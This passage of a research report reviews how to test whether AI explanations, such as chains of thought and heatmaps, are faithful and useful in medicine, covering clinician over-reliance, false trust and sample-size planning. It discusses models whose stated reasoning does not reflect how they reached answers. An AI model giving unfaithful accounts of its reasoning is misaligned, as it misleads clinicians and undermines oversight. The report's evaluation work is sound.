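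Human labels show a gap between domains too. Shen et al. had two specialists in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Unfaithful reasoning was more common on factual and biology questions than on logic and mathematics. Difficulty may explain part of this gap. The biology questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard benchmark, and the labellers marked 52% of the chains that led to wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of the chains that led to right answers.

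The labelling rules may also favour some subjects. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and biologists may leave out steps that everyone in their field knows, which mathematicians are more likely to write down.

### When the test itself does not carry over

A falling score can mean that a test has become less accurate. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) examined this with six detectors, which are programs that classify a chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. It used arithmetic, competition mathematics, common-sense questions and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks.

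The detector based on edits to the chain of thought had the highest AUC in its training domain (0.85) but the lowest in other domains (0.61, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC of a detector based on the stability of the model's attention values fell only from 0.77 to 0.72. A maker that chose its test by accuracy in a familiar domain could therefore end up with the least reliable one in a new domain.

Mohammad and colleagues found that random variation between training runs accounts for over 80% of the inconsistency in only one of their six detectors, and for 27% to 30% in the other five. Yet they state that it accounts for over 80% of the detectors' inconsistency, which plays down the role of changed conditions such as new wording or a different language.

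They sensibly warn against assuming that a detector trained on school arithmetic will work on medical diagnoses. But they did not test any medical or legal reasoning, so we don't know how much worse a detector would perform there.

### Whether the standard should change

Mohammad and colleagues also argue that what counts as faithful reasoning depends on the domain. They would call a logically sound legal argument unfaithful if it ignored settled case law. In medicine, their definition of faithfulness would include agreement with the accepted standard of care, because a detector that fails to flag a breach of guidelines could hide a dangerous error. They recommend writing such criteria down and judging detectors against them.

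They are right that lawyers and doctors need these things from an explanation, but the definition of faithfulness should not include them. Suppose a model recommends an antibiotic because of an outdated guideline and gives that guideline as its reason. The explanation is faithful, and a doctor can use it to catch the error. Under the broader definition it would fail, while an explanation that cited the current guideline might pass even if that guideline had played no part in the answer. It would be safer to define faithfulness the same way in every domain and test agreement with precedent or guidelines separately.

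The same distinction helps with medical advice that changes between patients. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might advise a person with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person also mentions a new supplement with a lot of caffeine, the model might advise stopping the supplement. The first explanation would then poorly predict the second answer, although the advice changed for a good reason. A tester would have to decide which new facts a medical explanation should allow for before treating the lower score as a fault.

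*T-FIX* (2025) is a benchmark that judges written explanations by what experts in each domain consider important, so it measures what this report calls plausibility. Language models scored higher on judging politeness and emotion than on gallbladder surgery and heart conditions, where they repeatedly used a narrow set of the experts' criteria. The accuracy of a model's answers was not consistently linked to its agreement with experts. But because the criteria differ between domains, a lower score for surgery could mean worse explanations or stricter experts, and a maker can't apply a score from one domain to another if the two scores measure different things.

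The threshold for passing may also have to differ between domains. Mohammad and colleagues consider missing unfaithful reasoning worse than raising a false alarm in medicine, whereas in law too many false alarms might tire reviewers. They suggest a threshold of 0.4 for medicine and 0.6 for law. But under their rule, reasoning passes when it scores above the threshold, so these values would make the medical test easier to pass. To match their argument, the threshold should be higher for medicine than for law.

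Medical criteria need checking against doctors' judgement as well. Xu and colleagues weighted changes of answer by how dangerous they considered them, giving a change from a serious diagnosis to a harmless one a weight of 1.0 and the reverse a weight of 0.3. Software identified serious diagnoses from a list of 18 terms, such as "sepsis" and "stroke". When two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, both judged the same ten to be harmful, but the software had flagged only two of the 75. It missed harmful choices of treatment because those answers did not name a serious disease.

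## Whether tested explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still fail to help a doctor, and only a test of usefulness can detect this. The doctor may not understand the explanation or may lack the time to study it. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer on average when they saw a detailed diagram of an image classifier's reasoning, whereas ordinary heatmaps added no time. The doctor may also trust the system more just because it offers a reason. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that explanations often fail to make people more critical of AI because readers use low-effort shortcuts instead of analysing the content.

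### How trials detect over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means overriding the system when it is right.

A trial can detect over-reliance only if it includes cases where the AI is wrong. If the AI were right every time, a doctor who always agreed with it would get a perfect score. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting decisions that changed from right to wrong as well as those that were corrected.

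In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, physicians who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when the AI was right. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. Always deferring to the AI would have produced rates of 100% and 0%, so these physicians were selective, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them.

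*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors only if they arrived before the doctors had formed a view. A trial that asks doctors for a first answer before showing them the AI's output may therefore understate the influence of an AI whose output appears as soon as the doctor opens the file.

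Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate, so these results don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

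### Heatmaps that showed a model's bias

A doctor who sees a heatmap highlighting something irrelevant ought to realise that the model is broken. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each read nine descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

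Six of the cases came with AI predictions, two came without them, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The heatmaps showed such faults, for instance by highlighting low bone density in these older patients.

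Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Sound AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did little to offset the bias, but the trial gives no sign that they made things worse, since the fall was larger without them. Afroogh and colleagues leave out this larger fall when they cite the 9.1-point fall with heatmaps in their case against relying on explanations.

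Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. To treat highlighted bone as a warning, a clinician has to notice it, remember that bones thin with age and suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. Most of the participants treat patients, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better. The study was also a web survey, which differs from work on a ward.

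These heatmaps, like the one that highlighted background text, were probably faithful but implausible, so a maker that tested both faithfulness and plausibility could have found the bias before release. A faithful explanation may therefore be more useful to a tester who is looking for faults than to a busy clinician who isn't.

### False trust in written explanations

Written explanations are easier to understand than heatmaps, but they may also be more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, recruited online, who were shown difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong,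 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as follows:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
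|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a model's chain of thought helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. People who saw it made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments for both sides. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that one-sided arguments and chains of thought persuade people without informing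 them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The groups were also small, with about 100 wrong answers each, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and the two-sided one lowered it by 7.3, so either change could be due to chance. The two-sided format is promising, but this experiment can't show that it reduces over-reliance.

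Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. But DeepSeek-V3, a different model, wrote the one-sided argument after R1 had answered, so it couldn't have been a record of R1's process. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

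A maker can't establish that an explanation is useful by asking users whether it helped, just as doctors' ratings of chatbot replies were a poor guide to faithfulness. Users' stated doubts can also be misleading. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway.

### Trials in which explanations improved decisions

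The largest recent trial of written explanations among doctors, by Spitzer and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

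| | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The chain of thought also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute to radiologists spotting GPT-4's errors in its reasoning. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, which shows that radiologists who read the chain of thought followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis.

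Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the chain of thought made no significant difference. They point out that this restriction excluded the cases where the format mattered most. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have tended to raise their scores.

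The content of the reasoning seems to have mattered less than its presence. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and scores for the factors behind it. The average difference between their doses and an expert panel's fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation added. The total improvement was statistically significant, but the additional improvement with the explanation was not. Practice may also have helped, because all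 the clinicians saw the same patients in each round and went through the conditions in the same order, although rounds were at least a week apart.

He and colleagues then secretly made the explanations faulty in ten cases by shuffling the scores among the factors. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. Unlike the radiologists, these clinicians responded to the content of the explanations. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves got worse.

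The genuine explanations may have had a weakness too, because doctors and engineers had adjusted the explanation algorithm until its output agreed with medical knowledge. The adjustment raised the overlap with the factors that experts considered most important from 58.6% to 80.6%. This made the explanations more plausible, but it could also hide anything odd that the dosing model relied on. The expert review by He and colleagues didn't test for this, because the reviewers judged the explanations against medical knowledge.

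The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that, of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar examples. In another, it rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included heatmaps, but that gain reflects the whole system rather than the heatmaps alone. A count of positive studies is also weak evidence about over-reliance unless the studies included enough wrong predictions.

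No type of explanation has consistently outperformed the others in these trials. A list of alternatives led radiologists to follow wrong advice, while arguments on both sides may have made exam readers more careful. This may be because the radiologists' list contained no arguments against its first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can also look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth.

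### Why the AI's error rate matters

An explanation that makes readers agree with the AI more often helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose that, without explanations, doctors decide correctly for 80% of patients when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong. With explanations, the figures are 90% and 40%. The table shows the number of correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

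| AI error rate | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 780 | 850 | +70 |
| 30% | 740 | 750 | +10 |
| 40% | 720 | 700 | −20 |
| 50% | 700 | 650 | −50 |

The explanation and the doctors' response to it are the same in every row. The point at which the benefit disappears is:

break-even error rate = gain when the AI is right / (gain when right + loss when wrong)

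Here the gain is 10 points and the loss is 20, so the break-even error rate is 10/30, or 33%. In medicine, a point gained and a point lost may not matter equally. If each mistake caused by wrong advice did ten times as much harm as each mistake prevented by right advice, the loss would count as 200 points and the break-even rate would be 10/210, or about 5%. At an error rate of 10%, the explanations would then do more harm than good, despite the 70 extra correct decisions.

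Real effects can be more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not statistically significant. If both changes are real and equally important, the break-even error rate is 4.7/(4.7 + 2.3), or 67%, and few hospitals would accept an AI that was wrong that often. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps whether or not the model was biased, so on those figures there is no break-even point.

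In most of these trials, researchers choose the AI's error rate. Palod and colleagues set it at 50% because they wanted an unreliable AI. The overall accuracy from such a trial doesn't apply to a product that is wrong 5% of the time. If the trial reports results separately for right and wrong advice, the product's maker can at least recalculate the net effect for its own error rate, and do so again when a new model version or a new group of patients changes that rate.

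### Why the reader matters

That calculation works only if the new readers respond as the old ones did, and experience seems to change how they respond. In He and colleagues' trial, clinicians with one to three years of experience chose significantly better doses with the AI and its explanations. More senior clinicians hardly improved, but both groups became more confident. The 2025 paper on arousal diagnostics cites a 2023 study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

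Readers' knowledge of the particular question may also matter. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, those who read the chain of thought judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 63.6% with the chain of thought and 80.0% without. These subgroups are too small to prove that the chain of thought helps one group and hinders the other, but a maker that tested an explanation only on trainees would have little basis for claiming that it helps consultants.

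How people read explanations may also change as they get used to a system. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make their system credible, and a doctor who has seen an AI succeed for months may stop reading its explanations closely. If a new version makes fewer errors, each error could then cause a larger loss than the trial measured.

The user can affect how often the AI is wrong. The review of thyroid diagnosis describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound software that assesses nodules. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the probe's angle, pressure and focus changed the images it received. With only five patients, the range is very uncertain. But if operators differ by half that much, the same explanation could help in one clinic and do harm in another that uses the same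 software on similar patients.

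## How a test for each model and domain would be designed

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three language models to help its staff in four domains: emergency triage, medication advice, specialist referrals and clinic letters. Each model can show either its chain of thought or a short explanation written after the answer. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 configurations, and a good result for one may not hold for the others.

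The hospital would fix each configuration, state what its explanations should do, choose tests, sample cases and set a pass mark. It would then try the explanations on users and report the results. It should settle the claim, the tests and the pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could choose them to suit the model it prefers.

### Fixing the configuration and the claim

Small details of a configuration can greatly change the result. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examines a model that predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. An attribution method scores each type of evidence, such as brain scans or spinal fluid, and a language model turns the scores into a report for the doctor. Some reports say whether a test that the patient hasn't had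 would change the prediction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got this right 6% of the time with one prompt and 82% with another that gave it a template to fill in. Kamalov compared four language models, five ways of handling missing data and four ways of prompting, a total of 80 configurations for one clinical task.

The hospital also has to fix the test set-up. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored short descriptions of what individual features inside a language model respond to. On one measure, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores for the smaller model they studied, while the design of the tool that extracted the features accounted for less than 7%. A hospital that redraws cases until it likes the result would be exploiting the same kind of variation, although the descriptions in this study were not clinical explanations.

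Testing the whole product is better than testing the bare model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. It used generalizability theory, a statistical method for estimating how much each part of a test contributes to the variation in scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because a model's rank often depended on the software around it. The benchmarks measured success at tasks rather than explanations.

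The claim has to be specific enough for a test result to contradict it, which "This system is explainable" is not. The hospital might instead claim that the explanation mentions any fact about the patient whose removal changes the model's answer. Each test case is then one removal that changes the answer, and the explanation fails if it omits the removed fact.

### Where a domain ends

One language model can do many tasks, so it is hard to say where a domain ends. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 workshop about two products with this problem. The document reports the delegates' views and is not MHRA policy.

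TORTUS listens to consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a medical device in the lowest risk class. It is hard to say when help with notes becomes help with diagnosis. If a patient mentions chest pain and the software writes "chest pain", it is documenting the consultation, but if it adds "possible angina" to the letter when nobody in the room said so, it has arguably begun to diagnose.

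Numan presents its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool, not a medical device. It plans to let Nu explain customers' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might become a medical device once it interpreted a person's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. But they could not tell from the current rules whether "you are anaemic" counts as a diagnosis when "you have low iron" might not. They also thought advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, normally lifestyle advice, might count as medical for someone on obesity medication.

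The delegates thought that the answers to such questions should depend on the product's actual functions and risks, regardless of its maker's intentions or disclaimers. They suggested technical limits, such as restricting the model to predefined uses, but worried that frustrated users would turn to general chatbots with no such limits.

So the hospital can't simply copy its domains from the makers' statements of intended purpose. It should list the tasks and patients it has in mind, then try requests just outside the list. If the system for clinic letters sometimes suggests diagnoses, the hospital can block them and test the block, or treat diagnosis as a fifth domain, which would add six configurations.

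### Choosing tests that can find the errors

No single test suits every task. In Zaman and Srivastava's comparison, paraphrasing the reasoning worked best on a counting task, while CC-SHAP did well on fact-checking. The hospital therefore needs some cases in each domain where it knows what a faithful explanation would contain.

Kamalov's study shows how to create such cases for one clinical decision. Amyloid PET scans are expensive and many patients at memory clinics have not had one, so a doctor wants to know whether ordering one would change the prediction. Kamalov took 307 patients who had every result, hid some of the results and ran the prediction model on the remaining ones. The language models also wrote reports for 40 of these patients. Kamalov could then restore a hidden result to see whether it moved the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points, and therefore whether a report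 had been right about that result.

With ordinary prompts or a template, the three open models got only 27% to 41% of these statements right. When software checked each statement against the prediction model and sent the wrong ones back for revision, accuracy rose to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for Claude. The attribution scores also mistakenly gave an average of 12% to 23% of their total weight to tests that the patient hadn't had, and larger shares made the reports less accurate. A maker that tested only the written reports could miss this cause of errors.

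Kamalov also used a rule-based program to check whether the reports got the direction of each factor right, such as whether a scan result raised or lowered the risk. A review of 50 reports found that 27 got a direction or a fact about the patient wrong, and the program had flagged none of them. By the program's measure, revising the reports made their statements about direction almost perfectly faithful, but revision made no clear difference when language models did the judging. The review also found that small models told to name the missing tests sometimes named one the patient had had, an error Kamalov had not planned to look for.

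A language model drafted the review's 50 assessments, and a physician confirmed all of them without changes. Independent assessments by two physicians would have been better evidence. But even this limited review overturned a conclusion based on thousands of reports, so the hospital should have clinicians read a few dozen explanations in each domain before it trusts an automated test.

### Sampling cases

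The test cases should resemble the work the system will do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends weighting results by an operational profile, which describes how often users make each kind of request. If 70% of medication questions concern dose and 30% concern interactions, the dose result should make up 70% of the overall score and the interactions result 30%.

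A sample that mirrors ordinary work contains few rare emergencies. If 2% of triage patients have sepsis, a random sample of 246 patients will include about five with sepsis. The hospital can sample extra sepsis patients, report their results separately and weight them at 2% in the overall figure.

Wrong answers need the same treatment, because a misleading explanation does the most harm when the answer is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, 246 random answers include about 25 wrong ones. An 80% pass rate among those 25 would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The hospital would need about 2,460 answers to get 246 wrong ones, which is feasible only if it can use old records with known diagnoses.

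The claim about removed facts also limits the usable cases to those where removing a fact changes the model's answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, only 10% to 12% of removals did so. At that rate, the hospital would need more than 2,000 removals to get 246 usable cases.

It would be tempting to make many removals from each patient's record, but cases from the same patient tend to pass or fail together. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of how chatbots yield to false medical claims, gives the standard correction:

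design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With three cases per patient and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the hospital needs 492 cases to learn as much as it would from 246 separate patients. In that study, people checked an AI judge on 480 items built from ten medical questions, or 48 per question. Even with a ρ of 0.1, those 480 items would give about as much information as 84 independent ones. Kamalov's 51,200 reports are also about just 40 patients, of whom 12 developed dementia, and Kamalov widened the margins of error to allow for this.

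### Setting the pass mark by harm

Lago and colleagues set no pass marks, so the hospital could start from the harm that a misleading explanation could do:

highest acceptable failure rate = harmful decisions the hospital will accept / (number of patients × chance that a failure leads to a harmful decision)

Suppose the hospital gives medication advice for 10,000 patients a year and will accept ten harmful decisions caused by misleading explanations. If one failure in ten leads to such a decision, the maximum acceptable failure rate is 10/(10,000 × 0.1), or 1%, and the pass mark is 99%. For clinic letters, where perhaps one failure in 100 leads to harm, the same calculation gives a maximum failure rate of 10% and a pass mark of 90%.

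How many harmful decisions to accept is a moral and political choice that no test can settle. The chance that a failure leads to harm is a factual matter, but estimating it requires trials with users, so the hospital may have to start with a cautious guess and revise it.

Delegates at the MHRA workshop noted that a low error rate can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. If a product advised a million patients and its maker still accepted only ten harmful decisions, the failure rate could be no higher than 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. The maker could reasonably accept more total harm when more patients benefit, but it should say so openly.

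### How many cases 24 configurations need

The number of cases depends on whether the hospital wants to estimate a rate or only to show that it exceeds the pass mark. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For each configuration, estimating a rate of about 80% with a margin of error of 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 cases. The 24 configurations together require 5,904.

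Showing that a rate is at least 90% can take far fewer cases. If the true rate were just under 90%, the chance of 29 passes in a row would be about 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. So 29 cases without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. A 99% pass mark requires 299 cases without a failure.

Running 24 tests makes it more likely that at least one bad configuration will pass by chance. If all 24 configurations were just below the pass mark and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, assuming the results were independent. Using the same patients for every model would make the results less independent, but the problem would remain. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 24, which increases the number of cases needed, as the table shows.

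| What the hospital wants to show | Failures allowed | Cases per configuration | Cases for all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of about 80%, to within 5 points | Any number | 246 | 5,904 |
| At least 90% | 0 | 29 | 696 |
| At least 90% | 2 | 61 | 1,464 |
| At least 90%, corrected for 24 tests | 0 | 59 | 1,416 |
| At least 99% | 0 | 299 | 7,176 |
| At least 99%, corrected for 24 tests | 0 | 615 | 14,760 |

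Small tests also reject good explanations. A configuration with a true rate of 95% would pass 29 cases without a failure only 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would do so 75% of the time. Allowing two failures in 61 cases gives the same assurance that the true rate is above 90%, and the 99% configuration would then pass 98% of the time. The extra cases mostly protect makers of good products, who therefore have a reason to pay for them.

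The hospital can reduce the work by using one set of 246 patients per domain, or 984 in all, for all three models and both types of explanation, although a person or a program still has to judge 5,904 explanations. It could also stop the test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned model runs and never changed the score by more than 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because stopping as soon as the score reached the pass mark would give a poor configuration many more chances to pass by luck.

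### Clinicians' time

Running the models costs little compared with paying clinicians to review the explanations. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, two oncologists each reviewed 125 items. Both reviewed 25 of the same items, so together they covered 225. They only had to judge whether an automatic scorer's verdict was reasonable, and they could see the guideline's answer. At 125 items per specialist, the hospital would need 48 specialists to read each of its 5,904 explanations once.

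Readers also need training. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), researchers validating one rating scale for AI-written summaries wanted at least five physicians to complete 84 evaluations each, or 420 in total. Three senior physicians prepared example cases and trained the raters, who practised before the evaluation began.

The obvious way to save effort is to have a language model judge the explanations and clinicians check a sample. *Why LLMs Give In* reports strong agreement between people and its AI judge (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Kamalov's rule-based program failed, which shows that an automatic check can also be almost worthless. The hospital would therefore have to check the AI judge in its own domains.

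*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents software that does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases, and the same limit applies to the human labels used to correct an AI judge. Fifteen labels for each of 24 configurations would require 360 reviews. If each review takes five minutes, which is a guess, clinicians would spend 30 hours on them, compared with 492 hours for all 5,904. But 15 is a bare minimum, because even if the clinicians agreed with the judge in all 15 cases, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the judge is right at least 82% of the time.

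### When results from other domains can help

The hospital could manage with fewer cases if its domains had similar pass rates. Suppose the explanations pass 70% of 50 cases in medication advice, while the average across all domains is 80%. A combined estimate for medication advice is:

estimate = w × domain's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of cases in the domain and σ² is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a rate of 80%. The spread τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across domains. If domains differ a lot, τ is large and the domain's own result gets most of the weight.

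With a τ of 0.10, w is 0.76 and the combined estimate is 72%. With a τ of 0.02, w is 0.11 and the estimate is 79%. If the pass mark were 75%, the same 50 cases would lead to a fail under the first assumption and a pass under the second. The borrowed evidence carries as much weight as σ²/τ² cases, which is 16 if τ is 0.10 and 400 if it is 0.02.

For a domain with no cases, the hospital has only the average and the spread. If τ is 0.10, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 100%, which is too wide a range to justify letting doctors rely on the explanations. If τ is 0.02, the range is 76% to 84%, which might be enough where errors do little harm.

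The range for an untested domain therefore depends on τ, the standard deviation of the true rates across domains, which a hospital with four domains can hardly estimate. Suppose the four rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if the hospital had measured each rate perfectly and the true rates followed a bell curve, the 95% range for τ would run from about 6 to 37 points, which would widen the range for an untested domain to about 44% to 100%. With 20 domains, the range for τ would be about 8 to 15 points. Chance also makes τ harder to estimate. With 50 cases per domain, four domains with identical true rates of 80% would typically show a standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

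An analysis in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covered four safety benchmarks, four kinds of surrounding software and at most six models. It estimated how far a model's standing would hold up under other benchmarks and software. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range from 0.00 to 0.88, which is compatible with almost any conclusion.

Spreading cases over more domains helps much more than adding cases in the same few. Suppose τ is 0.10 and the hospital has 400 cases to estimate an average across many domains. If it takes them all from two domains, the standard error is 7.3 points, and even unlimited cases from those domains would reduce it only to 7.1. If it spreads the 400 cases over eight domains, the standard error falls to 4.1. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern for AI agents. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of a benchmark's model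 rankings by at most 0.10, but spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised it from 0.44 to 0.75.

Hierarchical models are statistical models that estimate the domain rates and their spread together. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, adapted them to AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested a related method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the method's accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, and it measured their uncertainty more efficiently, but it relied on more assumptions, only some of which testers can check. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that few AI evaluators use hierarchical models, even though methods that ignored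 the grouping of the data gave biased results.

*Walk the Talk?*, by Matton, Ness and colleagues, is a rare study that applies a hierarchical model to explanations. The team could afford only 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each version of a question. They pooled information across those questions but analysed a set of questions about social bias separately. Even with this pooling, GPT-4o's medical faithfulness score was 0.34, with a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.65. For almost any useful pass mark, that range is too wide to show whether the model would pass. The models tested are now old, but a newer model tested on 30 questions could easily have a range as wide.

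Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method shares evidence between related subdomains, such as programming in Python and in C++, but treats broad domains such as law and programming as independent. They leave the assessor to decide case by case where one domain ends. In the hospital, an assessor might reasonably share evidence between questions about antibiotic doses and questions about painkiller doses, but should not share it between medication advice and clinic letters, because some models' scores have differed so much between tasks.

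The hospital should decide which domains are related before it sees their results. It should use the same claim and test in each domain, and check that the test works there. It should collect some cases in every domain it plans to use. For medication advice, where the pass mark is 99%, the safest rule is to use borrowed evidence to help choose which configurations to test, and to require a pass on the domain's own cases.

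### Testing with users and reporting the results

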